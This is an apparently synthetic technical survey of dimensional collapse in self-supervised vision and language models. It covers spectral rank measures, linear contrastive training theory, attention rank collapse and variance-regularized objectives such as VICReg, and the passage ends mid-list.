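# Dimensional collapse in self-supervised learning and the effects of rewarding representation geometry in language models

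## Representations, their spectra and collapse

Dimensional collapse occurs when a neural network's internal vectors occupy only a small part of the space available to them. For example, a network may turn every image into a list of 128 numbers, yet produce lists that differ from one another along far fewer than 128 directions. Vision researchers began to study dimensional collapse closely around 2021, in networks that learn from unlabeled images, and measured it with statistics of the networks' vectors. Since 2025, some researchers have also used such statistics as rewards for training language models. The model writes a response, a program computes the statistic from the model's vectors for that response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The effect on the vectors matters as well as the effect on the text, because researchers also use the vectors to study what a model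 has learned and to monitor it while it runs.

### The spectrum

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a vector of activations, which is its representation of the input. A language model processes text in word-sized pieces called tokens, and each layer produces one representation per token, which researchers often call a "hidden state".

Collapse is a property of a set of representations. For n representations z₁, …, zₙ with mean z̄, the covariance matrix is

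C = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ.

The diagonal of the covariance matrix C holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of coordinates. The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions in the space, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the representations along its eigenvector. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in descending order. It can also be computed from the singular values σᵢ of the matrix whose rows are the n centered representations, since λᵢ = σᵢ²/n.

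*Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a statistics tutorial, illustrates the extremes with four variables of equal variance. If the four are uncorrelated, the spectrum is flat, (1, 1, 1, 1), and the cloud of data points is equally wide in every direction. If all four are perfectly correlated, the spectrum is as steep as it can be, (4, 0, 0, 0), and the points lie on a line. Two perfectly correlated pairs, with no correlation between the pairs, give (2, 2, 0, 0).

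### Self-supervised learning and collapse

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabeled data. In one common form, a program makes two altered copies, or views, of each image by cropping it, shifting its colors or blurring it, and training makes the representations of the two views more similar. The network should learn to represent what the views share, such as the object in the picture, and ignore the alterations. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) explains that the choice of alterations therefore affects what the network learns. For example, training with some grayscale views makes the representation less sensitive to color.

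Taken alone, this objective has a trivial solution, which is to map every image to the same vector so that all pairs of views agree perfectly. This is called complete collapse, and it makes the network useless because its output doesn't distinguish one image from another.

Contrastive learning rules the trivial solution out with negative examples. Two views of one image form a positive pair, and the other images in the batch serve as negatives. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is low only when the positive pair lie much closer together than the negatives do. In the form that Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) analyze in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, image i contributes

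−log [ s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / ( s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) + Σⱼ s(zᵢ, zⱼ) ) ], with s(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2),

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ come from the two views and each zⱼ comes from a different image. Under complete collapse every distance is zero and every s equals 1, so with k negatives the loss is log(k + 1). It approaches zero when the positive pair coincide and the negatives are far away.

SimCLR, a well-known contrastive method, adds a small network, the projector, on top of the main network, the encoder. The loss acts on the projector's output, which vision researchers call the embedding. After training, practitioners discard the projector and use the encoder's output because that output performs better on later tasks. Researchers can compute a spectrum from either output, and the two spectra can differ a great deal. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR with and without a projector, the encoder's output lost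 dimensions only in the model without one.

Negative examples push the representations of different images apart, but they do not prevent dimensional collapse, in which representations differ from one another but occupy only a low-dimensional part of the space. Jing and colleagues trained a SimCLR model with a two-layer projector for 100 passes over ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional embeddings on the validation images. Different images still had different embeddings, but a number of the matrix's singular values had fallen to zero, which means that the embeddings did not vary along the corresponding directions.

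### Measures of dimensionality

The ordinary rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values, is a fragile measure of this because rounding error can turn an exact zero into a tiny positive number. It also gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as the leading one. The measures below are continuous instead. Let pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ be the share of the total variance along direction i.

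The effective rank is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares, exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ). Roy and Vetterli introduced it in *The Effective Rank* (2007) and proved that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals k. For two strongly correlated Gaussian variables, the ordinary rank is 2, while the effective rank is only slightly above 1. Roy and Vetterli also interpreted the effective rank as a measure of how many coefficients an approximation needs. The product of R independent random vectors with M components each has M^R coefficients. As R grows, roughly the effective rank to the power R of them are enough to make the approximation error vanish. The best-known use of the effective rank in machine learning is *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which compared vision models without labels.

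The participation ratio is (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ², or equivalently 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ². It also equals k for k equal eigenvalues. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of the rank. If one of those k eigenvalues shrinks but stays positive, the ratio falls to between k − 1 and k.

The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, Σᵢ σᵢ² / σ₁². On centered data this equals Σᵢ λᵢ / λ₁ = 1/p₁, so it depends on the leading direction's share of the variance but not on how the rest is distributed.

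The effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank are all exponentials of Rényi entropies of different orders. The effective rank uses order 1, which is Shannon entropy. *BenchScope* (2026), a paper about redundancy in benchmarks, identifies the participation ratio as the case of order 2. The stable rank is the limit as the order goes to infinity. A higher order gives more weight to the large eigenvalues and never gives a larger result. The full ordering is stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ effective rank ≤ rank. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives the inequality between the participation ratio and the effective rank.

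The power-law decay exponent α describes how steeply the spectrum falls, with λᵢ ∝ i^(−α). With α = 1 the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with α = 2 it is a hundredth, so a larger exponent means fewer dimensions in use. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found spectra of roughly this form in language models and tracked them during training. They point out that α is convenient because, unlike the effective rank, it does not depend on the width of the layer.

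Anisotropy means unequal spread across directions. Li and colleagues use the word for the steepness of the spectrum. Other work on language models measures anisotropy by the average cosine between pairs of representations, which is close to 1 when they all point in roughly the same direction. The two measures can disagree. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, equals the squared length of the mean vector, but the covariance matrix leaves the mean out. Vectors in a narrow cone around one axis therefore have a high average cosine, but their spectrum is nearly flat if they spread evenly around that axis.

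None of the spectral measures depends on scale, so centered representations can all shrink by the same factor toward a single point without changing the effective rank. If they collapse completely, every eigenvalue is zero and the formulas divide zero by zero. On uncentered data, identical nonzero vectors form a matrix with one nonzero singular value, and all three rank measures equal 1.

### Two spectra, two orderings

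Two small spectra are enough to make the measures disagree.

| Measure | Formula | (4, 2, 1, 1) | (3, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | Σλᵢ / λ₁ | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² | 2.91 | 2.58 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ) | 3.36 | 2.73 |

For the first spectrum, the total variance is 8, so the stable rank is 8/4 and the participation ratio is 64/22. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and their entropy is 1.75 log 2, so the effective rank is 2^1.75. For the second spectrum, the total variance is 7, and the same steps give a stable rank of 7/3, a participation ratio of 49/19 and an effective rank of 2.73.

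The first spectrum has the higher dimensionality by effective rank and participation ratio, but the second has the higher stable rank, even though one of its four dimensions is empty. Stable rank depends only on the leading direction's share of the variance, which is 50% in the first spectrum and 43% in the second. The spectrum (4, 4, 0, 0), with half its dimensions empty, has a stable rank of exactly 2.00, the same as (4, 2, 1, 1). The effect of rewarding rank therefore depends on which measure is used. Training that maximizes stable rank can let small dimensions collapse as long as the largest one shrinks relative to the total, whereas effective rank falls when variance moves from the small dimensions to the large ones.

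### Differences of convention

Published values of a measure with the same name often come from different calculations. For example, some papers subtract the mean from the representations and others do not. Without centering, the spectrum is that of C + z̄z̄ᵀ instead of C. Suppose the centered spectrum is (4, 2, 1, 1) and the mean has a squared length of 20 and points along the first direction. The uncentered spectrum is then (24, 2, 1, 1). The stable rank drops from 2.00 to 1.17 and the effective rank from 3.36 to 1.75, even though the differences between the representations are the same. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a paper on how similar the outputs of language models are, reports that the mean direction dominated the uncentered spectrum of its text embeddings. Jing and colleagues and Li and colleagues define their covariance matrices on centered data.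 The definition of RankMe has no centering step, and neither does the definition of the stable rank in *SR-GRPO* (Tang and Yang, 2025).

Authors also differ on whether they normalize the singular values or their squares. Roy and Vetterli's formula takes the singular values of whatever matrix the user supplies. The singular values of a covariance matrix are variances, while those of the stack of representations are proportional to standard deviations, which are more even. Garrido and colleagues use the stack and Li and colleagues use the covariance matrix, but both call the result RankMe. If the covariance eigenvalues are (4, 2, 1, 1), using the stack gives 3.83 and using the covariance matrix gives 3.36. The stable rank has a similar problem. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) applies the sum-of-squares formula to the covariance matrix, which squares the eigenvalues and lowers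 the score for the same spectrum from 2.00 to 1.38.

Which vectors are analysed matters at least as much. Li and colleagues collect the last token's representation from many different texts, so their spectrum describes variation between texts. Tang and Yang stack the token representations from a single response into a matrix, so its spectrum describes variation within that response. A matrix with T rows has at most T nonzero singular values, so the stable rank of a T-token response cannot exceed T, however wide the layer is.

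Papers also use similar names for different measures. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) uses "effective dimension" for the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is the stable rank of centered data. *BenchScope* abbreviates the participation ratio as ED, and Del Giudice applies "effective dimensionality" to the whole family of measures. An effective dimension of 3 in one paper and 5 in another may therefore describe the same spectrum. Even with a single measure, RankMe, Garrido and colleagues advise comparing only runs of the same training method, because rank is not the only thing that affects performance.

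### Rewards, probes and monitors

To turn any of these numbers into a reward, researchers need a training method that accepts an arbitrary score. Policy optimization is such a method. It treats the language model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and adjusts the weights so that responses with high rewards become more probable. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, a reward function scores each one, and the score rᵢ becomes an advantage:

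Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

*GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, stresses that training reinforces a response only if it scores above its group's average. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer, one correct response out of four gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all four responses receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect in that round.

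Not all versions of GRPO divide by the standard deviation. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) omit this step when training a small web-browsing agent in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, which would make the advantages in the example 0.75 and −0.25. The update weights each advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond set limits, 0.80 and 1.28 in their setup, and an optional penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The procedure doesn't restrict what the reward measures, and Tang and Yang use the stable rank of a response's activations as the reward.

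A linear probe is a linear classifier that reads a property from a representation. To fit one, a researcher collects representations h of inputs with known labels, such as the object in an image or the truth of a statement, and finds a direction w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b separates the classes. Linear probing is the default test of a trained encoder in self-supervised vision. The score's variance across inputs is wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the representations, so it depends on the spectrum of C. If w lies entirely in collapsed directions, this variance is zero and every input receives the same score. When a model is trained further, a probe fitted beforehand and left unchanged is called fixed, and one fitted again on the changed model is called refitted.

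A monitor is a detector that runs while a model is in use and flags outputs or internal states. Some monitors read only the text, while activation-based monitors compute a score from the model's representations, often with a linear probe, and flag cases where the score crosses a threshold. Developers choose the probe's direction and the threshold using one version of the model. If later training moves the representations, the monitor may flag too much or too little, even when the property it should detect is still present.

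Roy and Vetterli devised the effective rank as a quantity to optimize, for signal-processing problems in which the right parameter values make a certain matrix lose rank. They needed a smooth substitute for the ordinary rank, which gradient methods cannot minimize because it takes only whole-number values. In their test case, locating diffusive sources from tomographic measurements, the matrix is guaranteed to have low rank at the correct answer. Neural networks have no comparable guarantee that a higher rank is better. Del Giudice notes that measures of this kind do not separate signal from noise. For example, adding independent noise of variance 1 in every direction changes variances of (4, 2, 1, 1) to (5, 3, 2, 2), which raises the effective rank from 3.36 to 3.70 and the stable rank from 2.00 to 2.40. Gan and colleagues found a high rank in a model that had stopped working. At too high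 a learning rate, their agent's success rate fell from 49.1% to zero, while the effective rank of a late layer was 13.9, compared with 9.2 before the reinforcement learning.

Neural network researchers first used these measures as diagnostics for models trained on other objectives. What happens to a model's representations, and to the probes and monitors that read them, when the model is trained to optimize the measures themselves?

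## Theory of how contrastive training and attention lose dimensions

The InfoNCE loss has no term that lowers rank, and its negative examples push embeddings apart, yet SimCLR's embeddings still lose dimensions. To find out why, Jing and colleagues analyzed linear networks, where they could write down how the weights change during training. They found that strong augmentation, which makes the two views of an image very different, can shrink individual directions. They also found that in networks with two or more layers, large directions outgrow small ones even when augmentation is weak.

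### Strong augmentation in a one-layer model

The first model has a single weight matrix W, which maps an input x to an embedding z = Wx. Augmentation adds random noise to the input, so input i has two views, xᵢ and xᵢ′. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the InfoNCE loss changes the weights according to

dW/dt = WX, with X = Σ̂₀ − Σ̂₁,

Σ̂₀ = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ and Σ̂₁ = Σᵢ (1 − αᵢᵢ)(xᵢ′ − xᵢ)(xᵢ′ − xᵢ)ᵀ.

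Σ̂₀ is a weighted covariance of the data, built from differences between inputs. Σ̂₁ is a weighted covariance of the augmentation, built from differences between two views of the same input. The weight αᵢⱼ is the pair (i, j)'s share of the denominator in the loss for input i, so negatives with nearby embeddings get the largest weights.

If X stays fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0) exp(Xt). Along an eigenvector of X with eigenvalue μ, the weights change by a factor of exp(μt). They grow in directions where the data vary more than the augmentation and shrink toward zero in directions where the augmentation varies more.

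Suppose two directions each have a weighted data variance of 1, and their weighted augmentation variances are 0.5 and 1.5. The eigenvalues of X are then 0.5 and −0.5. If both weights start at 1, they reach 2.72 and 0.37 at t = 2. For inputs with variance 1 in each direction, the embedding variances are then 7.39 and 0.14, and the effective rank has fallen from 2 to 1.09. Jing and colleagues checked the prediction in a simulation with 16 directions and added noise to eight of them. Strong noise made singular values of the weight matrix vanish.

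### Unequal growth in deeper models

When augmentation is weak, every eigenvalue of X is positive and a one-layer model keeps all its dimensions. With a second linear layer, so that z = W₂W₁x, the equations become

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀW₂W₁X and dW₂/dt = W₂W₁XW₁ᵀ.

The growth of each layer now depends on the other layer. These equations keep W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ constant while both matrices grow without limit, so the difference becomes negligible by comparison. As a result, the output directions of the first layer line up with the input directions of the second. The proof assumes that the singular values within each layer are distinct. Once the layers are aligned, their singular values form pairs σ₁ and σ₂ that evolve independently of the other pairs:

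dσ₁/dt = μσ₁σ₂² and dσ₂/dt = μσ₂σ₁², where μ = vᵀXv and v is the pair's input direction.

A large pair therefore grows faster than a small one, even in relative terms. Take two directions with μ = 1 in both. In the first, both layers start with a singular value of 1, and in the second, both start at 0.8. The solution is σ(t) = σ(0)/√(1 − 2σ(0)²t), which gives 3.16 and 1.23 at t = 0.45. The embedding variances are the fourth powers of these numbers, so they go from 1 and 0.41 to 100 and 2.28. The effective rank falls from 1.83 to 1.11, although neither direction has shrunk. In a one-layer model both weights would have grown by the same factor and the effective rank would not have changed. (The formula goes to infinity at t = 0.5 because X is fixed. In real training, X shrinks as the embeddings move apart, which slows the growth.)

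Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On Understanding and Mitigating the Dimensional Collapse of Graph Contrastive Learning*, derived the growth equation for K-layer networks that process graphs. Combined with the InfoNCE gradient above, it gives ds/dt = Kμs^(3 − 2/K) for a singular value s of the product of all the layers. The exponent is 1 for one layer, 2 for two layers and close to 3 for many, so the advantage of large singular values increases with depth. Jing and colleagues observed the same trend in small simulations of linear networks and of networks with ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

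### The loss landscape

Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022), in *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*, dispute the first mechanism. Instead of following the weights with X fixed, they looked for the points where training can stop. For small weights, they showed that the loss of a linear model is approximately

L = −Tr(WBWᵀ) + ⅛ Var(‖W(x − χ)‖²),

where x and χ are views of different inputs. A direction collapses if B has a negative eigenvalue there. For plain InfoNCE, B is simply the data covariance A₀, so augmentation cannot make an eigenvalue negative. The augmentation covariance C drops out because it enters the loss twice with opposite signs. Attraction between two views of one input shrinks the noisy directions, but views of different inputs also contain noise, and the repulsion between them expands those directions by the same amount.

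For Gaussian data, a direction with data variance a and augmentation variance c ends up with a squared weight of a / (2(a + c)²). With data variances of 1 and augmentation variances of 0.5 and 1.5, the squared weights are 0.22 and 0.08, and the effective rank is 1.78. Under Jing and colleagues' fixed X, the effective rank would approach 1. Stronger augmentation shrinks a direction's weight but never to zero, which a 32-dimensional simulation by Ziyin and colleagues confirmed.

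The dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. If the second augmentation variance were 20, that direction's squared weight would be 0.001 and the effective rank 1.03, which is hard to distinguish from collapse in practice. Some changes to the setup also bring back exact collapse. Leaving the positive pair out of the loss's denominator changes B to A₀ − C/N for a dataset of N examples, a tiny effect when N is large. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, subtracts a constant from every eigenvalue of B. Normalizing the embeddings to a fixed length, as SimCLR does, has a larger effect, because sufficiently strong augmentation then always collapses the directions it acts on. Jing and colleagues' conclusion about strong augmentation therefore holds for normalized embeddings, but their explanation is incomplete.

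### What negative examples prevent

InfoNCE depends only on distances between embeddings. When the embeddings have completely collapsed, almost any small spread among them lowers the loss. In the analysis by Ziyin and colleagues, W = 0 is a local maximum of the plain InfoNCE loss, so training moves away from it.

Once the negatives are far apart along a few directions, spreading them along another brings little benefit. A negative at distance 4 adds exp(−8), or about 0.0003, to the denominator, whether that distance lies along one direction or is spread over a hundred. The gradient also cannot create variation along a direction that has none. The gradient on each embedding is a weighted sum of differences between embeddings, so if all the embeddings lie in a plane, it pushes them only within that plane.

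*Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) proves a related result, that for losses based on cosine similarity the gradient is zero when all embeddings lie on one line. Such states are not necessarily stable. Ziyin and colleagues found that they are saddle points in the linear model with plain InfoNCE, so a small push in the right direction is enough to leave them. Training can still end up in one, as in an experiment in the 2025 paper where a learning rate of 1 sent the embeddings into a one-dimensional subspace. The paper attributes this to repulsion that overshot.

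### Harmful and harmless collapse

Losing a direction does harm only if a later task needs it. Ziyin and colleagues showed this with two input features, one that determines a label and one irrelevant to it. They multiplied the repulsion term of InfoNCE by β = 0.5, which changes B to A₀ − 0.5C. A feature then collapses when its augmentation variance is at least twice its data variance.

Suppose both features have variance 1. If the noise is split evenly between them, both collapse when the total noise variance reaches 4, and a regression that predicts the label from the representation gets worse. If all the noise falls on the irrelevant feature, only that feature collapses, when the noise variance reaches 2, and the regression improves. Noise on the relevant feature alone would erase the information about the label. Losing either feature alone leaves one nonzero eigenvalue in the spectrum,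 so every rank measure equals 1, even though a linear probe for the label would work only if the relevant feature remained.

This example is linear, but Ziyin and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image network, ResNet-18, trained with SimCLR. As they strengthened the augmentation, the loss surface around the last layer changed from showing no collapse to showing dimensional collapse, and then complete collapse.

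### The projector and DirectCLR

Because the layers align during training, the last layer of the encoder can rotate to match a linear projector. A rotation inside the projector should therefore make no difference, and a diagonal matrix should be enough. Training also drives the projector toward low rank, so a projector fixed at low rank from the start should work too. Jing and colleagues built DirectCLR to test these two predictions. It has no trainable projector and applies InfoNCE to the first d₀ of the encoder's 2,048 outputs, which is equivalent to using a fixed diagonal projector with d₀ ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

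They trained each variant on ImageNet for 100 passes and measured its accuracy with a linear probe on the encoder's output.

| Projector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Trained, orthogonal | 52.2% |
| Trained, diagonal | 60.2% |
| Trained, any linear map | 61.1% |
| Fixed, low-rank | 62.3% |
| Fixed, low-rank and diagonal (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |
| Trained, two nonlinear layers | 66.5% |

The results fit both predictions. A diagonal projector did almost as well as an unrestricted linear one, and the low-rank projectors did best among the linear variants. An orthogonal projector, which can only rotate or reflect, barely helped.

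The nonlinear projector still did best, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why. DirectCLR also relies on nonlinear layers. The encoder outputs beyond the first d₀ receive no gradient directly from the loss, yet they carry useful information, since a probe on the first d₀ outputs alone reached only 47.9% accuracy. That information arrives through a skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, so the encoder's last block acts as a nonlinear projector.

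Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, located the rank loss by comparing the spectra of successive layers. When they trained SimCLR without a projector, the spectrum of the encoder's final layer dropped sharply, but the layer before it had almost the same spectrum as in a model with a projector. With a projector, the very small eigenvalues appeared in the projector's last layer instead. Even Barlow Twins, whose loss decorrelates the output dimensions, collapsed more than SimCLR when neither had a projector. In these networks, the spectrum of the layer that feeds the loss does not reliably indicate the spectra of earlier layers.

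### Rank collapse with depth

In work on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, "rank collapse" usually means that the token representations within a single input become alike. Dimensional collapse concerns representations of different inputs, and one can occur without the other. For example, a model might give every token in a text the same vector while the vectors of different texts vary in all directions. The stable rank of each response, as Tang and Yang compute it, would then be 1, but the spectrum across texts, which Li and colleagues use, could be flat.

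Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, makes the tokens more similar through repeated averaging. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The token's output is an average of all the tokens' values, with weights set by comparing its query with their keys.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, measured how far tokens are from being identical by subtracting the best-fitting common vector from all of them. The remainder is the residual, res(X). For L layers of attention alone, with H attention operations per layer, they proved that

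‖res(Xᴸ)‖ ≤ (4βH/√d)^((3ᴸ − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖^(3ᴸ),

where β limits the size of the weights and d is the length of the queries and keys. If the first factor is 1, each layer at least cubes a residual below 1. A residual of 0.5 falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. The power is three because the differences between tokens enter through the queries, the keys and the values.

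Transformers also have skip connections, which let a token's vector bypass any layer. Dong and colleagues proved that with skip connections there are weights for which the residual never shrinks, for example when all value weights are zero. So collapse is avoidable, but a trained model won't necessarily avoid it. When they removed the skip connections from three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the token vectors rapidly became alike.

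The role of feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, is less clear. In Dong and colleagues' theory, they can slow the collapse by enlarging differences between tokens. They did not seem to help in the three models without skip connections, but their inputs there were unlike those from training. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) argues that skip connections generally prevent exact collapse on their own, and that feed-forward layers are needed to create directions that attention cannot reach. The supporting theorem covers "almost every" rank-deficient input, which is a weak guarantee because rank-deficient matrices are themselves a set of measure zero. Tokens that are already identical also stay identical, because they receive identical updates.

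Partial collapse is the more realistic concern. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, found that tokens in untrained transformers with skip connections still become more aligned in deeper layers, unless each layer's contribution is scaled down in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. *Mind the Gap* (2024) shows that a longer context can also make tokens alike at initialization. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports that tokens also become noticeably similar within trained models, namely GPT-2 Medium and an image transformer, even though both have skip connections and feed-forward layers. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved that limiting which tokens can attend to each other can slow the collapse. They also refuted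 Dong and colleagues' claim that layer normalization, a rescaling step, has no effect on it.

Noci and colleagues also proved that the query and key weights receive no gradient when all tokens are identical, because changing where a token attends makes no difference if every token has the same value. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, tested what this means for repairing collapse. They trained language models with 9 to 11 million parameters and gradually weakened the skip connections to 2% of normal strength. The stable rank of the last block fell below 1.5, and the models predicted text hardly better than a table of word frequencies.

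Hofmann and Mäder then added loss terms that favored a higher stable rank or less similar tokens. None of these terms restored the rank while the skip connections were still weak. One term's gradient was about 9% as large as the main task's, but almost none of it reached the late layers where the collapse was happening. Bringing the skip connections back to full strength restored the rank in all 18 networks, but a normal stable rank was not evidence that a network worked normally again. Each still ended with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats higher than a healthy network's, though lost training time may explain part of the gap.

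### Linear theory and trained transformers

The equations for contrastive learning do not apply directly to language models. A language model usually learns by predicting the next token, so there are no pairs of augmented views and nothing that corresponds to Σ̂₁. Li and colleagues use a separate toy model for next-token prediction.

Linear networks also cannot increase the rank of their representations from one layer to the next, as nonlinear networks can. Suppose a layer maps the numbers −1, 0 and 1 to the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1), which lie on a line. ReLU turns them into (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which don't lie on a line. The rank of the centered points rises from 1 to 2, so a low-rank weight matrix in one layer does not imply low-rank representations in the next.

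Part of the second mechanism appears in practice. *Rank Minimization, Alignment and Weight Decay in Neural Networks* tracked the weights of image, speech and language networks, including transformers. Large singular values grew much faster than small ones, which lowered the effective rank of the weight matrices. But neighboring layers were only weakly aligned, so the proof by Jing and colleagues, which depends on alignment, cannot fully explain the pattern. Weight decay strengthened both the alignment and the loss of rank.

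## Experiments with objectives that enforce variance

Negative examples prevent complete collapse, but the embeddings can still shrink along individual directions. By 2021, vision researchers had developed variance-regularized objectives, which replace the negative examples with loss terms that keep the embeddings spread out. These objectives also make collapse easier to study, because a researcher can remove one term, retrain the network and compare the results.

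### Barlow Twins and VICReg

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, sent two views of each image through the same network. Across a batch of images, they computed the correlation Rᵢⱼ between coordinate i of the first view's embedding and coordinate j of the second's. The loss is

Σᵢ (1 − Rᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rᵢⱼ².

The first sum is the invariance term, which is zero when each coordinate is perfectly correlated between the two views. The second is the redundancy reduction term, which is zero when different coordinates are uncorrelated. Shrinking the embeddings doesn't lower the loss, because correlations don't depend on scale.

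After the encoder was trained for 300 passes over ImageNet, a linear probe on its output reached 71.4% accuracy. Without the redundancy reduction term, accuracy fell to 57.3%. The invariance term alone can be zero even when all the coordinates are copies of one another, so it permits dimensional collapse. With only the redundancy reduction term, accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance level for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

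Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, gave the variance a term of its own. For n images with d-dimensional embeddings zᵢ and zᵢ′, the loss combines three terms:

- invariance: s = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖²
- variance: v = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Cⱼⱼ + ε))
- covariance: c = (1/d) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

C is the covariance matrix of one view's embeddings, and ε is a small constant. The variance and covariance terms apply to each view separately. The variance term is positive whenever a coordinate's standard deviation is below 1. Bardes and colleagues used the standard deviation instead of the variance because the variance's gradient shrinks toward zero as the embeddings get closer together, so it would do little to separate them.

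The loss also needs the covariance term c because the variance term v can be zero even when the variables are copies of one another. For four variables of variance 1, v is zero (ignoring ε) regardless of how they are correlated. In contrast, c is 0 if they are all uncorrelated, 1 if they form two uncorrelated pairs of copies, and 3 if all four are copies.

The ablations, each with 100 passes over ImageNet, agree with this picture.

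| Terms in the loss | Weights of s, v and c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | 1, 0, 0 | collapse |
| Invariance and covariance | 25, 0, 1 | collapse |
| Variance and covariance | 0, 25, 1 | collapse |
| Invariance and variance | 1, 1, 0 | 57.5% |
| All three | 25, 25, 1 | 68.6% |

The covariance term cannot replace the variance term, because identical embeddings have zero covariance. The variance term alone prevents complete collapse but allows redundant coordinates. Its 57.5% is close to what Barlow Twins reached without redundancy reduction.

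Bardes and colleagues also added their two terms to SimSiam, a method that normally avoids collapse by blocking the gradient through one view and adding a small network, the predictor, to the other. SimSiam collapsed without the predictor and batch normalization. In that version, the variance term raised accuracy to 56.8%, and both terms together raised it to 66.1%. The terms made almost no difference in unmodified SimSiam, which already avoids collapse and reached 67.9% without them.

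With 1,000 passes, VICReg and Barlow Twins both reached 73.2%, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

### The isotropic Gaussian as a target

Barlow Twins and VICReg constrain only variances and correlations, which do not determine the shape of the embedding distribution. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue that embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian when the later tasks are unknown. In this distribution, all coordinates are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. They analyze linear and nonlinear probes separately, comparing distributions with the same total variance.

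The analysis of linear probes uses ridge regression, which shrinks the fitted weights toward zero by penalizing large ones. If the true weights lie along a direction with eigenvalue λ, a penalty of strength κ on the same scale removes a fraction κ/(λ + κ) of them. With a penalty of 1 and the spectrum (4, 2, 1, 1), a task that depends only on the last direction loses half of its weight, compared with a third under the flat spectrum (2, 2, 2, 2). A task that depends only on the first direction loses a fifth, so the uneven spectrum is better for that task. Every uneven spectrum is worse for at least one task than the flat spectrum with the same total.

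Without a penalty, the total variance of the fitted weights is proportional to Σᵢ 1/λᵢ, which is 2.75 for the uneven spectrum and 2.00 for the flat one. The noisier weights do not make the probe's predictions noisier, because an unpenalized linear probe makes the same predictions after any invertible linear change of its inputs.

The case for a Gaussian shape comes from nonlinear probes. One such probe predicts the label of a new embedding by averaging the labels of all training embeddings within a small radius r₀. Where the density p of the embeddings slopes, more of these neighbors lie on the denser side, which biases the average. Over all queries, the part of the mean squared bias that depends on p is

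r₀⁴ τ² J(p) / (K + 2)², with J(p) = ∫ ‖∇ log p(z)‖² p(z) dz,

where K is the number of dimensions and τ² describes how quickly the labels change. J(p), a form of Fisher information, is the average squared slope of the log density. For a given covariance matrix C, it is at least tr(C⁻¹) = Σᵢ 1/λᵢ, and only a Gaussian reaches this minimum. If the total variance is fixed, the sum is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal. The isotropic Gaussian is therefore the unique optimum. Balestriero and LeCun reach the same optimum for kernel regression, which gives nearby neighbors more weight, by minimizing an upper bound on the worst-case bias.

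The proof has several premises:

- The density and the labels are smooth functions of the embedding, and the radius is small.
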